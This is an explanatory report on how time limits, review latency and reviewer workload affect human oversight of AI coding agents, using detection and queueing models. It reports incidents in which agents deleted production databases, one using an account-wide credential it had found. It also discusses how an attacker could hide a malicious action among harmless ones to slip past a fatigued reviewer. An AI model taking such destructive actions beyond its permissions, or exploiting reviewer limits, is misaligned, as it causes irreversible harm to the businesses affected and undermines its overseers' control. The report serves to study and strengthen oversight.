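# Time pressure in human oversight of AI: synchronous and asynchronous review

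## What synchronous and asynchronous review mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system produces or does and correct it when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring, which means looking for signs of trouble, and intervening, which can mean correcting one output, halting the system or passing the case to someone else. In synchronous review, the system sets the timing, and a person judges while it acts or waits for an answer. In asynchronous review, the person reads a record or a queued item and judges it when ready. This distinction is separate from whether the judgement comes before or after the output takes effect, although everyday usage tends to conflate the two.

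Suppose a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software commands on its own) is repairing the database behind a small web shop. It wrongly concludes that a table of customer orders is redundant and is about to delete it. The shop's developer might encounter this deletion in one of four ways.

| Who sets the pace | Before the deletion takes effect | While it takes effect, or afterwards |
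|---|---|---|
| The system (synchronous) | Quick approval: the agent stops at the command and waits for a yes or no | Live monitoring: the agent keeps working while the developer watches and can stop it |
| The reviewer (asynchronous) | Held review: the deletion sits in a proposed change that reaches the database only after someone has examined it | After-the-fact review: the developer reads the log later and restores the table if that is still possible |

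Current products use most of these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding tool that relied on quick approval until August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default for most subscribers. The same announcement includes an example of held review, in which engineers at Nuro let agents run overnight and find finished code changes waiting for review in the morning.

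In April 2026, an AI agent took about nine seconds to erase the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). A person watching live would have had at most that long to read the command, understand it and stop it. The data was later recovered.

The second case, from July, is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which rests on the developer's own account. An agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and all 22 tables of a live database disappeared, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The agent had given the tool the address of the live database instead of a disposable one. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes the disposable database at the start of every run, without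 asking. A yes-or-no prompt before the command would have come in time to prevent the loss, but the developer might well have approved it, because the command's name suggests a comparison. The developer would have needed to stop and check the address to see the danger.

### Gates, switches and the moment of effect

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by its causal role. With a "human-in-the-loop", the process yields no output without that person's contribution. With a "human-on-the-loop", the process yields its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. An older scale of automation levels treats this difference as just one more step: at level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. The difference matters in practice when the human doesn't respond. If the developer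 has gone to lunch, the table is safe under an approval requirement but lost once a veto window expires.

Within the switch role, Baum and Laux distinguish three modes. A synchronous overseer monitors in real time and can intervene immediately. An asynchronous overseer reviews daily logs or weekly audits and changes the system's future behavior. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system runs and revises them with experience, for instance by giving the agent a credential that cannot delete tables. The April deletion shows what can happen without such limits. Writing for Railway, which hosted the database, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a credential with access to the whole account, although narrower ones existed. The table above omits anticipatory control because it doesn't involve reviewing particular outputs,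 but it does affect how many outputs need a reviewer.

Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous from asynchronous review by whether it happens before or after a decision takes effect, however long the wait. If decisions go out only after a batch review, they call this "synchronous with latency". The label is slightly awkward under their own definitions, because a batch that cannot go out without a sign-off has a gate in front of it. It fits better when the batch goes out by default at the end of the review period. Their distinction suits their question, which is whether a person can still change a particular decision.

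This report classifies review by pace rather than by the moment of effect, so held review counts as asynchronous. Classifying by the moment of effect would put a four-second approval prompt and an overnight examination in the same class, and those are the two conditions to compare to learn whether more time helps people find flaws. The table keeps the moment of effect as its second dimension, which preserves Baum and Laux's distinction.

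Separating the two dimensions also helps with a case that their scheme handles less well. They describe asynchronous review as acting on future behaviour, not on the decision already made, but a late reviewer can sometimes reverse the decision itself. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's programming interface used to carry out such deletions immediately, with no undo, but has held them for 48 hours since the April incident. A developer who reads the log the next morning can now recover the data. The important quantity here is the irreversible share, the part of an error's harm that nobody can undo by the time of the review.

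Baum and Laux would also object to counting every gate as oversight. On their account, a person who must click "approve" on each item and does so without judgement is a component of the process, not an overseer of it. The point is fair, but it concerns how well someone does the job. Companies install approval prompts as a safeguard, and one can measure how often they work.

### Deliberation time, latency and time pressure

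"Time for review" can refer to different things. Deliberation time is the time a reviewer spends thinking about one item. Latency is the time between an output or action and the moment a person can correct it. Time pressure is any limit, quota or incentive that makes reviewers spend less time than they would choose.

A reviewer can take a long time to respond and still spend little time deliberating. If the agent deletes the table at two in the morning and the developer opens the log at nine and studies it for six minutes, the latency is about seven hours and the deliberation time is six minutes. If the agent asks permission at noon and the developer comes back from lunch at one and clicks "yes" after four seconds, an hour of work is lost even though the request gets only four seconds of thought. Long latency also carries a risk because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, the interval between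 a warning sign and the failure limits how late a useful intervention can come.

Synchronous review need not be hurried. Madden reports that recent versions of Prisma, the database tool in the July case, block the most destructive commands from any agent they detect until a human explicitly consents, and he mentions no time limit on the answer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a protocol called Agent2Agent, under which a task can enter an "input-required" state and resume once the missing answer arrives. Such a pause could last for days. Quick approval then becomes similar to held review, and the remaining difference is how much waiting delays the work. When the agent stands idle, the person at the keyboard knows that every minute of thought holds it up. The number of interruptions also matters. Zhu and Cai warn that approval prompts can be too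 frequent, be too technical, or arrive after the meaningful decision, and Anthropic found that paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered.

Asynchronous review can also be rushed. A reviewer with seven working hours and 140 queued changes has three minutes for each. If the agents start producing 420 changes a day, the reviewer has only one minute for each to keep up, even though nobody has set a deadline. Gaube and colleagues note that organisations can add to the pressure, for example by setting productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs.

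A quota can also be mild. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed the chat logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Over three months, the tutors found the load mostly tolerable. They complained that the task was repetitive and that they could not see whether their feedback changed anything. The feedback went into the assistant only once in that period. The review therefore had a weekly quota and very long latency, but apparently little time pressure.

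### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose the web shop's agents propose 1,000 database changes. The reviewer rejects 61 of them, and a later audit finds that 20 of the 1,000 were flawed.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects or stops, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects or stops, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Only 12 of the 61 rejections, about 20%, were right. This share is low because sound items outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more rejections than there are flawed items.

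Overall accuracy is a poor measure in such a setting. The reviewer judged 943 of the 1,000 changes correctly, or 94.3%, but someone who approved everything unread would have scored 98%. The catch rate doesn't have this problem, but it is usually based on few cases. With 20 flawed items, a 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from roughly 36% to 81%. The catch rate also doesn't reflect timing. Spotting the deleted table in next week's log counts as a catch, even if customers' orders have been affected in the meantime.

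### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can raise the catch rate to 100% by rejecting everything. To separate skill from mere readiness to reject, researchers use signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones. Response bias is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the item. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for someone checking AI-assisted work. With H for the catch rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

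d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the web shop, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9 and the criterion (c) about 0.7. A d′ of zero would mean guessing. A positive c here means a tendency to accept. The sign depends on what counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so it uses negative values for people who tend to accept.

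The two numbers matter for any study of time pressure because a fall in the catch rate can have two different causes, which the catch rate alone can't distinguish. Suppose a deadline cuts the reviewer's catches from 12 to 8. If false alarms also drop from 49 to about 15, d′ is still 1.9, so the reviewer can tell good from bad as well as before but has become more willing to let things through. Clearer instructions or different incentives might fix this. If false alarms instead rise to about 125, the leaning is unchanged but d′ has fallen to about 0.9, so the reviewer has become worse at telling good from bad and probably needs more time or better information.

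A leaning towards acceptance is not in itself a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the best threshold for rejecting an item, stated as how many times likelier the evidence must be if the item is flawed than if it is sound:

β* = (odds that an item is sound) × (stakes in a sound item ÷ stakes in a flawed item)

The "stakes" for such an item are the value of judging it correctly plus the harm of judging it wrongly. In the web shop, the odds are 49 to 1 that a change is sound. Under the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the reviewer's actual threshold is about 3.7. That would be ideal if the stakes were about thirteen times as high for a flawed change as for a sound one. Thirteen seems low when wrongly approving a change can lose a table of orders and wrongly rejecting one causes a few minutes' delay, so this reviewer should probably reject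 more changes.

An interface can change how readily people give a particular answer without changing how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools to explore the evidence with no recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion, which measures this threshold, was 0.19 lower than that of the group working alone, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with the recommendation. Sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a theme was present, did not differ significantly between the groups. The people exploring evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with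 28.9 for those with a bare recommendation, and were not significantly more accurate. The study does not isolate the effect of extra time, since the interface changed too, and a "hit" meant finding a real theme, not catching a faulty AI output.

### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. In the web shop it happened 8 times in 20. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists overreliance among the main criticisms of human oversight, noting that people may rely too heavily on automated outputs and so miss erroneous or unfair ones.

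Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, is one possible cause of overreliance. A developer who saw the orders table in use that morning and still accepts the agent's claim that it is redundant shows automation bias. A developer who had no time to look, or who does not know what the table is for, may accept the same deletion without this bias. Baum and Laux consider the bias a particular danger when one person both operates and oversees a process, and suggest that the system display disagreements between that person's judgement and an independent benchmark.

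The count of 8 missed flaws doesn't show which of these developers did the reviewing. To find out, an experiment has to give comparable people the same items with and without the machine's suggestion. Benk and Miller included a group without AI, but their criterion measures how readily people say "yes, there is a theme", and the machine could also recommend "no". To measure automation bias properly, researchers have to count how often people follow a wrong suggestion and how often they would have made the same mistake unaided.

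## How accuracy grows with time and what delay costs: the theory

More time would help a developer who approved the faulty deletion in a rush, but it would do much less for one who doesn't know what the orders table is for. A psychological model of quick decisions represents lack of time and lack of knowledge as separate quantities, and its formulas show how much accuracy a person can gain by taking longer. The downside of delay has to be calculated separately, and depends on how soon the harm becomes permanent and how many other items are waiting.

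### Evidence accumulation

Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model in 1978 to explain how people choose between two answers. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes such a decision as a noisy running total of evidence. Suppose a reviewer has to call a command safe or dangerous. The total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and each moment brings evidence that pushes it towards one of them. Some of the evidence is misleading, so the total wanders, but it tends to drift towards the correct answer if the reviewer can get real information from the command. The reviewer answers when the total reaches a boundary, and makes an error when noise carries it to the wrong one first.

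The drift v is the average speed of movement towards the correct answer, and it reflects the quality of the evidence. The boundary distance a is how much evidence the reviewer wants before answering. The noise s is the size of the random fluctuations. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give compact formulas for the results. With the correct answer at +a, the error at −a and a start at zero, they reduce to:

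probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Ratcliff and McKoon measure a from one boundary to the other, so their a is twice as large. The table shows the formulas' results for s = 1, with time in seconds.

| Boundary distance a | Good evidence (v = 1) | Weak evidence (v = 0.25) | No evidence (v = 0) |
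|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% correct in 0.23 s | 56% in 0.25 s | 50% in 0.25 s |
| 1.0 | 88% in 0.76 s | 62% in 0.98 s | 50% in 1.00 s |
| 1.5 | 95% in 1.36 s | 68% in 2.15 s | 50% in 2.25 s |

With good evidence, moving the boundaries from 0.5 to 1 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and adds about half a second to the decision. Moving them from 1 to 1.5 adds slightly more time but raises accuracy by only 7 points.

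Time pressure acts on the boundaries. In Ratcliff and McKoon's experiments, people watched a field of moving dots and judged whether the ones moving together were going left or right. The model could account for the effect of asking for speed instead of accuracy by changing only the boundaries, and for the effect of a harder display by changing only the drift.

The right-hand column matters most for oversight. If a reviewer doesn't know enough to tell a dangerous command from a safe one, v is zero and accuracy stays at 50% however long the review takes. The mean decision time is then a²/s², so a reviewer who demands twice as much evidence takes four times as long without becoming more accurate.

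The 50% figure assumes a neutral start. A reviewer who expects commands to be safe starts closer to the "safe" boundary. If the start is halfway between neutral and that boundary and the drift is zero, the formulas of Srivastava and colleagues give a 75% chance that the reviewer judges a command safe. This reviewer rejects a quarter of the dangerous commands and a quarter of the safe ones, so sensitivity (d′) is zero.

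Evidence can also favor the wrong answer. If a reviewer in the July database case relied mainly on the command's harmless-sounding name, v would be negative, and more deliberation would lower accuracy. At v = −0.25, accuracy falls from 44% to 32% as a rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

The basic model holds drift constant within a decision, so it leaves out a reviewer's ability to seek better evidence. Someone with five minutes can look up which database the address belongs to and replace misleading evidence with good evidence. Much of the value of a long review probably comes from such checks rather than from looking at the same command for longer. A prompt that displayed "live customer database" might give the reviewer the same information in two seconds.

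Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and they exclude reasoning tasks. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* cites an application beyond that limit, to a task that takes several seconds per trial. Reviewing a code change takes minutes and many steps. The model is still useful for distinguishing the quality of the evidence from the amount a reviewer requires, but its formulas are not a sound basis for estimating catch rates in code review.

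### Why slow decisions can contain more errors

Comparing quick and slow approvals in a company's logs can make extra time seem to reduce accuracy when it improves it. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) separates choice processes in which later answers are more accurate from those in which they are less accurate or equally accurate. In the diffusion model, the result depends on the boundaries, which set how much evidence the reviewer needs before answering. If the boundaries stay fixed, slow and quick answers on the same item are equally accurate. If the reviewer gradually settles for less evidence, later answers are less accurate.

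Hard items take longer to review and are easier to get wrong. In a log that mixes easy and hard items, the slow reviews may therefore contain more mistakes, even if every reviewer would have done worse with less time. To measure how time affects accuracy, a researcher has to vary the time allowed for comparable items.

How much evidence a reviewer should demand depends on what counts as success. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) uses a standard measure called the reward rate:

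reward rate = probability of a correct answer / (mean decision time + delay before the next item)

Widening the boundaries raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate usually rises and then falls. With v and s both equal to 1 and a one-second delay between items, the best boundary is about 0.4, and the reviewer is right only 69% of the time. With a ten-second delay, the best boundary is about 1.45, and accuracy is 95%. Someone who earns a reward for each correct decision and always has another item waiting therefore does best by hurrying. The measure treats an error as no worse than a missed reward, so it suits a laboratory game better than a production database, where an error can do damage.

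### A curve with a ceiling

In the basic diffusion model, any positive drift leads to near-perfect accuracy if the reviewer waits long enough. That is implausible for a code review. The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren described the relation in the 1970s with a curve that levels off:

d′(t) = λ × (1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t greater than δ, and zero before that

The delay δ is the time a person needs before they have any useful information. The rate β sets how steeply sensitivity then rises, and λ is the ceiling. A deadline makes a reviewer stop at an earlier point on the curve. Extra time can't raise the ceiling, but training or a more readable trace could.

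The delay δ matters for approval prompts. If a reviewer needs eight seconds to read a command and recall what the table contains, a four-second review has no value, and cutting a twelve-second review to eight removes everything the reviewer would have learned.

A smooth average can also hide a mix of two kinds of response. According to the fast-guess model, a rival account from the 1960s, a person either answers at once without taking in the item or processes it fully, and time pressure changes how often they do each. A catch rate of 12% could mean that all reviewers notice a little, or that most click without reading and a few read properly. A longer time limit would help reviewers who notice a little, but might not help those who don't read.

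### When a slower review prevents more harm

A worked example shows how accuracy and delay interact. Its numbers are an illustration, not a finding. Suppose the catch rate after t seconds of deliberation is:

d(t) = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−t/60))

The reviewer can find at most 80% of the flaws, and finds 63% of that maximum within the first minute. The share of all flaws caught is about 12% after 10 seconds, 51% after 60 and 79% after 300. These figures assume, for simplicity, that there is no initial delay δ.

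Let each flawed action cause harm H if nobody intervenes. A person who reviews it before it takes effect catches it with probability d(fast) and prevents all of H. A person who reviews it afterwards catches it with probability d(slow), but a share r of the harm is irreversible by then, so a catch saves only (1 − r) × H. The later review prevents more harm on average if:

(1 − r) × d(slow) > d(fast)

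Rearranging gives the condition r < 1 − d(fast)/d(slow). A five-minute review after the fact beats a 10-second approval when r is below about 0.85, and a 60-second approval when r is below about 0.36.

| Irreversible share r | Harm prevented by a five-minute review afterwards | Better than a 10-second approval (12%)? | Better than a 60-second approval (51%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | Yes | Yes |
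| 0.25 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.50 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 0.75 | 20% | Yes | No |
| 0.90 | 8% | No | No |

The 80% ceiling does not affect these thresholds, because it cancels out of the ratio, but the speed at which flaws become visible affects them a lot. If the time constant is 10 seconds instead of 60, as it might be for a command that plainly says "delete", after-the-fact review beats a 10-second approval only when r is below about 0.37, and it practically never beats a 60-second one. With a time constant of 300 seconds, the thresholds rise to about 0.95 for the 10-second approval and 0.71 for the 60-second one. After-the-fact review therefore has the greatest advantage for flaws that take long to see and are easy to repair.

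The share of harm that is irreversible usually grows the longer review is delayed. Suppose half of the remaining repairable harm becomes permanent every hour. A five-minute review must then happen within about 2 hours and 40 minutes of the action to prevent more harm than a 10-second approval, and within 39 minutes to prevent more than a 60-second approval. Harm can also become permanent all at once. Under Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions, a review after 40 hours protects the data itself nearly as well as one after four hours, but a review after 50 hours may be too late to recover it.

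An organisation can also use both kinds of review. At r = 0.5, a 60-second approval followed by a five-minute review prevents about 70% of the harm if the two reviewers miss flaws independently. If the later reviewer finds everything the earlier one would and more, the combination prevents 65%. The overlap matters because a subtle flaw is likely to escape both reviewers.

The inequality leaves out false alarms, although a mistaken rejection holds up sound work and a mistaken reversal can disrupt people who have already built on it. It also leaves out the harm caused by waiting for approval, and any effect of the rarity of flaws, although people tend to miss rare targets more often. Finally, it assumes that each reviewer examines every item, which may be impossible at five minutes per item.

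### What makes harm irreversible

Estimating r takes more than checking whether an undo command exists. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The person or agent responsible must have the authority to write that state back without someone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action can be logged well enough to meet the first condition and still fail the other two.

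Their experiments show how later work interferes with recovery. They tried to undo an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original contents but destroyed the other person's work. Merging both sets of changes worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the method deferred the decision. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row that someone had added since.

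Restoring an earlier state therefore doesn't always repair the damage. If customers place new orders between the web shop's faulty deletion and the developer's review, returning to last night's copy loses those orders. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo in terms of its consequences. Reverting a local file, for example, doesn't withdraw a software release that people have already downloaded. The paper also recommends more evidence and independent review before executing actions that are harder to repair, which is consistent with the inequality.

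Actions are hard to rate in advance. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry covers 536 tools that agents can call, with 62% in the class for read-only actions and 21% in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and in 67 Sufi rated the action as harder to recover from. The check was weak because Sufi rated most of the sample by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches, but it suggests that reasonable people could assign quite different values of r to the same tool.

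Delay can improve the evidence as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of verifying a task as:

cost of verification = expert's wage × feedback latency / expert's experience

Feedback latency here is the time until the true outcome is known, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. The model counts this time as a cost because an error remains a liability until it is detected. But a reviewer working after the fact also gains information during that time. Once customers complain that their orders have vanished, almost any developer can see that the deletion was wrong. In the diffusion model, this means v has risen. By then, however, some of the harm has already happened.

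### Waiting in the queue

A held item does no harm while it waits, but it delays the work, and the delay depends heavily on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose the web shop's agents refer 40 items an hour to one reviewer. The items arrive at random moments, and review times vary randomly around their average (in the standard model, they follow an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can finish μ items an hour and λ arrive, an item spends on average this long between referral and decision:

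W = 1/(μ − λ) hours

At 60 seconds per item the reviewer can finish 60 an hour, so W is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes. At 80 seconds the reviewer can finish 45 an hour and W is 12 minutes, so 20 extra seconds of deliberation quadruple the delay. At 300 seconds the reviewer can finish only 12 of the 40 items that arrive each hour, and the backlog grows by 28 an hour. The shop then needs at least four reviewers, or it must refer fewer than 30% of the items.

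The table combines these delays with the catch rates from the worked example.

| Arrangement | Mean time from referral to decision | Catch rate among the items reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 60 s per item | 3 minutes | 51% |
| One reviewer, 80 s per item | 12 minutes | 59% |
| One reviewer, 300 s per item | Grows without limit | 79% |
| Four reviewers, 300 s per item | About 10 minutes | 79% |
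| Five reviewers, 300 s per item | About 6 minutes | 79% |
| One reviewer, 300 s per item, a quarter of the items referred | 30 minutes | 79% |

Queues also form when approval is quick. If many agents share one reviewer, each agent is idle until its turn. When a review takes 80 seconds, an average of eight items are waiting or under review, compared with two when it takes 60 seconds.

Uneven review times add to the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula that applies to any distribution of review times:

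mean wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary relative to their average. If review times are exponentially distributed, c² is 1, and an average of 80 seconds per item gives a wait of 640 seconds before the review starts. If every review took exactly 80 seconds, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve. A few very long reviews raise c² and lengthen the wait, so one large code change can delay a dozen small ones.

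Limited capacity also changes the comparison between fast and slow review. One reviewer who spends five minutes per item can review at most 30% of the 40 items. If those items are chosen at random, the reviewer catches 79% of the flaws in them but only about 24% of all flaws. A 60-second review of every item catches 51%. With one reviewer, the five-minute review therefore does worse than the 60-second review even when all harm is reversible. It does better than a 10-second review of every item if r is below about 0.49.

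An automatic filter that sends the riskiest items to the reviewer could reverse the result. To match the 60-second review when all harm is reversible, it would have to place about 64% of the flaws in the 30% of items that the reviewer sees. Without such a filter, spreading the time evenly works better on this curve, because the first seconds on each item are the most productive. If the initial delay δ were long, very short reviews would be wasted, and concentrating the time on fewer items could work better.

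### Models of review capacity for AI agents

Several models from 2026 apply these ideas to people who review AI work, but they differ in what they assume gets worse as the load rises. In the simplest queue model, the reviewer keeps the same pace and accuracy, and only the delay grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead assumes that accuracy falls. Reviewers are perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, then their reliability drops by two percentage points with each additional request until it reaches 20%.

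Turan applied this assumption to 125 hand-labelled actions of a coding agent, many of them deliberately difficult. An automatic guard scored each action's risk and either allowed it or sent it to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success.

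Turan says that reviewing everything comes out worse because the model assumes fatigue, and no human reviewers took part. Anthropic's finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands after answering more prompts supports the direction of the effect, but it can't confirm a drop of two points per request or a floor of 20%. The model has no rest periods and no variable for time per item, so an organisation can't use it to decide whether to send fewer requests or spread the same number over a longer day.

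Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar conclusion without fatigue. Their reviewers sensibly check less when busy, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Review reduces the remaining risk along the same kind of saturating curve as in the worked example. A draft is worth checking only if its estimated chance of error exceeds:

threshold = θ/(κK)

Here θ is the loss that each unit of review time imposes on the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly review removes errors, and K is the loss from a missed error. In one of their numerical examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common and the team becomes busier. By their formula, a draft with a 20% chance of error would get about 19 minutes of review in the calmer setting and none in the busier one.

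They also include the work that missed errors create. In another example, a manual task takes one hour on average. The AI-assisted version averages 0.85 hours, which includes half an hour of review and occasional long repairs when an error slips through. Although AI-assisted tasks take less work on average, they wait longer in the queue when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the repairs make the workload so uneven. For the web shop, shortening reviews may therefore not relieve the queue if the missed flaws come back to the same developer.

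*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) models several operators who handle requests from agents. It compares the mean wait with a "reversibility window", the time during which an action can still be undone without growing costs. If the wait exceeds the window, review comes too late. In the paper's example, the system suspends purchase orders of at least €50,000 for up to 600 seconds and refuses them if nobody has decided by then.

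A single window is easier to specify than an irreversible share that grows over time, but it treats harm as fully repairable until the deadline. It also fits this example poorly, because a suspended order has had no effect that needs undoing. The 600 seconds therefore limit the delay to the business rather than the harm. The window makes more sense for actions that have already taken effect.

Many items can also miss the deadline even when the mean wait seems acceptable. If the web shop's reviewer spends 60 seconds per item, about 4% of items would take longer than ten minutes from referral to decision. At 80 seconds the share would be 43%, if late items stayed in the queue. Under Besanson's rule the system would refuse late items, which is safe for a purchase order but less obviously safe for an agent trying to stop an outage. One proposed remedy, a stricter trigger that escalates earlier,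 gives operators more notice but also sends them more requests, which lengthens the wait.

An older model, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), includes a harm from delay that the agent models mostly omit. Human decisions help train the algorithm that sorts the posts, so a long queue also delays the algorithm's improvement. The algorithm must account for the reviewers' current backlog when it selects posts to send them, whereas the classical approach assumes a fixed penalty per referral and an immediate answer.

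All of these models take the amount of incoming work as given or let a filter reduce it. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) examines what happens when that amount grows every year. Review is adequate only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the review time each one needs and C is the available reviewer time. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year and C grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, whatever the starting margin. At 30% annual growth and with no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. At the same growth rate, the web shop's reviewer, who is busy two-thirds of the time at 60 seconds per item, would reach the limit after about a year and a half.

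| Model | What happens when the load rises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple queue | Decisions take longer | Any change in how carefully people review |
| Turan | Reviewers miss more | Waiting time, rest and time per item |
| Bartolucci and Vivo | Reviewers check fewer items and spend less time on each | Fatigue, and differences between reviewers |
| Besanson | Decisions miss the reversibility window | Harm that becomes permanent gradually |
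| Naito | Review becomes partial or superficial | Measured values for load and capacity |

Naito's argument concerns fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work and the institution can't control how much arrives. A company that runs its own agents, however, can slow them down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When the load exceeds it, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends slipping known errors into the approval stream and measuring how many the reviewers catch. An organisation that did this at several levels of load would measure the curve that Turan had to assume.

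## Laboratory experiments on spotting falsehoods under time limits

Psychologists have measured some of the effects assumed in the queue and fatigue models. They gave people the same gambles, statements or news headlines with and without a deadline. The tasks usually took seconds and involved no AI. Deadlines tended to lower accuracy. How much they lowered it depended on how the limit compared with the time people would otherwise have taken, and on whether people knew enough to judge.

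### How people adapt to a deadline

A person short of time can do more than think faster. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, recorded what 16 students looked at while choosing among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The students had to move a cursor into a box to see a payoff or a probability, so the computer could log every look. They had 15 seconds for half of the 40 problems and no limit for the rest. The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten students and a 25-second limit.

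| | No limit (16 students) | 15 seconds (same 16) | No limit (10 students) | 25 seconds (same 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per problem | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, the students mainly sped up and showed only weak evidence of concentrating on the most likely outcome. With 15 seconds, they sped up more and clearly favored the most important information. They also began comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time instead of working through each gamble in turn. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first accelerate, then filter, and switch strategy only when neither is enough. That order is a hypothesis, because it comes from comparing two small groups rather than following the same people as the limit tightened.

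Their computer simulation shows why switching can make sense. A rule that weighs every payoff by its probability is the most accurate when time is unlimited. Under the tightest limit, its score fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one set of problems, on a scale where 0 is random choice. A cruder rule that eliminates gambles outcome by outcome, starting with the most likely outcome, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. The thorough rule did badly because time ran out before it had covered every gamble. A developer who reads the first half of a long code change line by line and never reaches the second half has the same problem. Skimming the whole change for destructive commands might work better.

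Practice also reduced the effect of the time limit. On the same scale, the students averaged 0.62 without a limit and 0.48 with 15 seconds, but most of the drop came in the first 20 problems. In the second half they did about as well with the limit as without it. A short experiment may therefore overstate how much a deadline hurts the performance of someone who is used to working under it.

Time pressure can also change which information people rely on. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, used the term "epistemic freezing" for settling on a judgement and becoming less aware of alternatives or conflicting evidence. In three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, time pressure led participants to give more weight to early information and to rely more on ethnic stereotypes and arbitrary starting numbers. Participants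 who feared that others would evaluate their judgement froze less. A 1985 follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, confirmed the result for early information in three more experiments.

The order of material in an agent's trace therefore matters when someone reviews it. If the trace opens with the agent's claim that the orders table is redundant, a hurried reviewer may give that claim more weight than a later query log that contradicts it.

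### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

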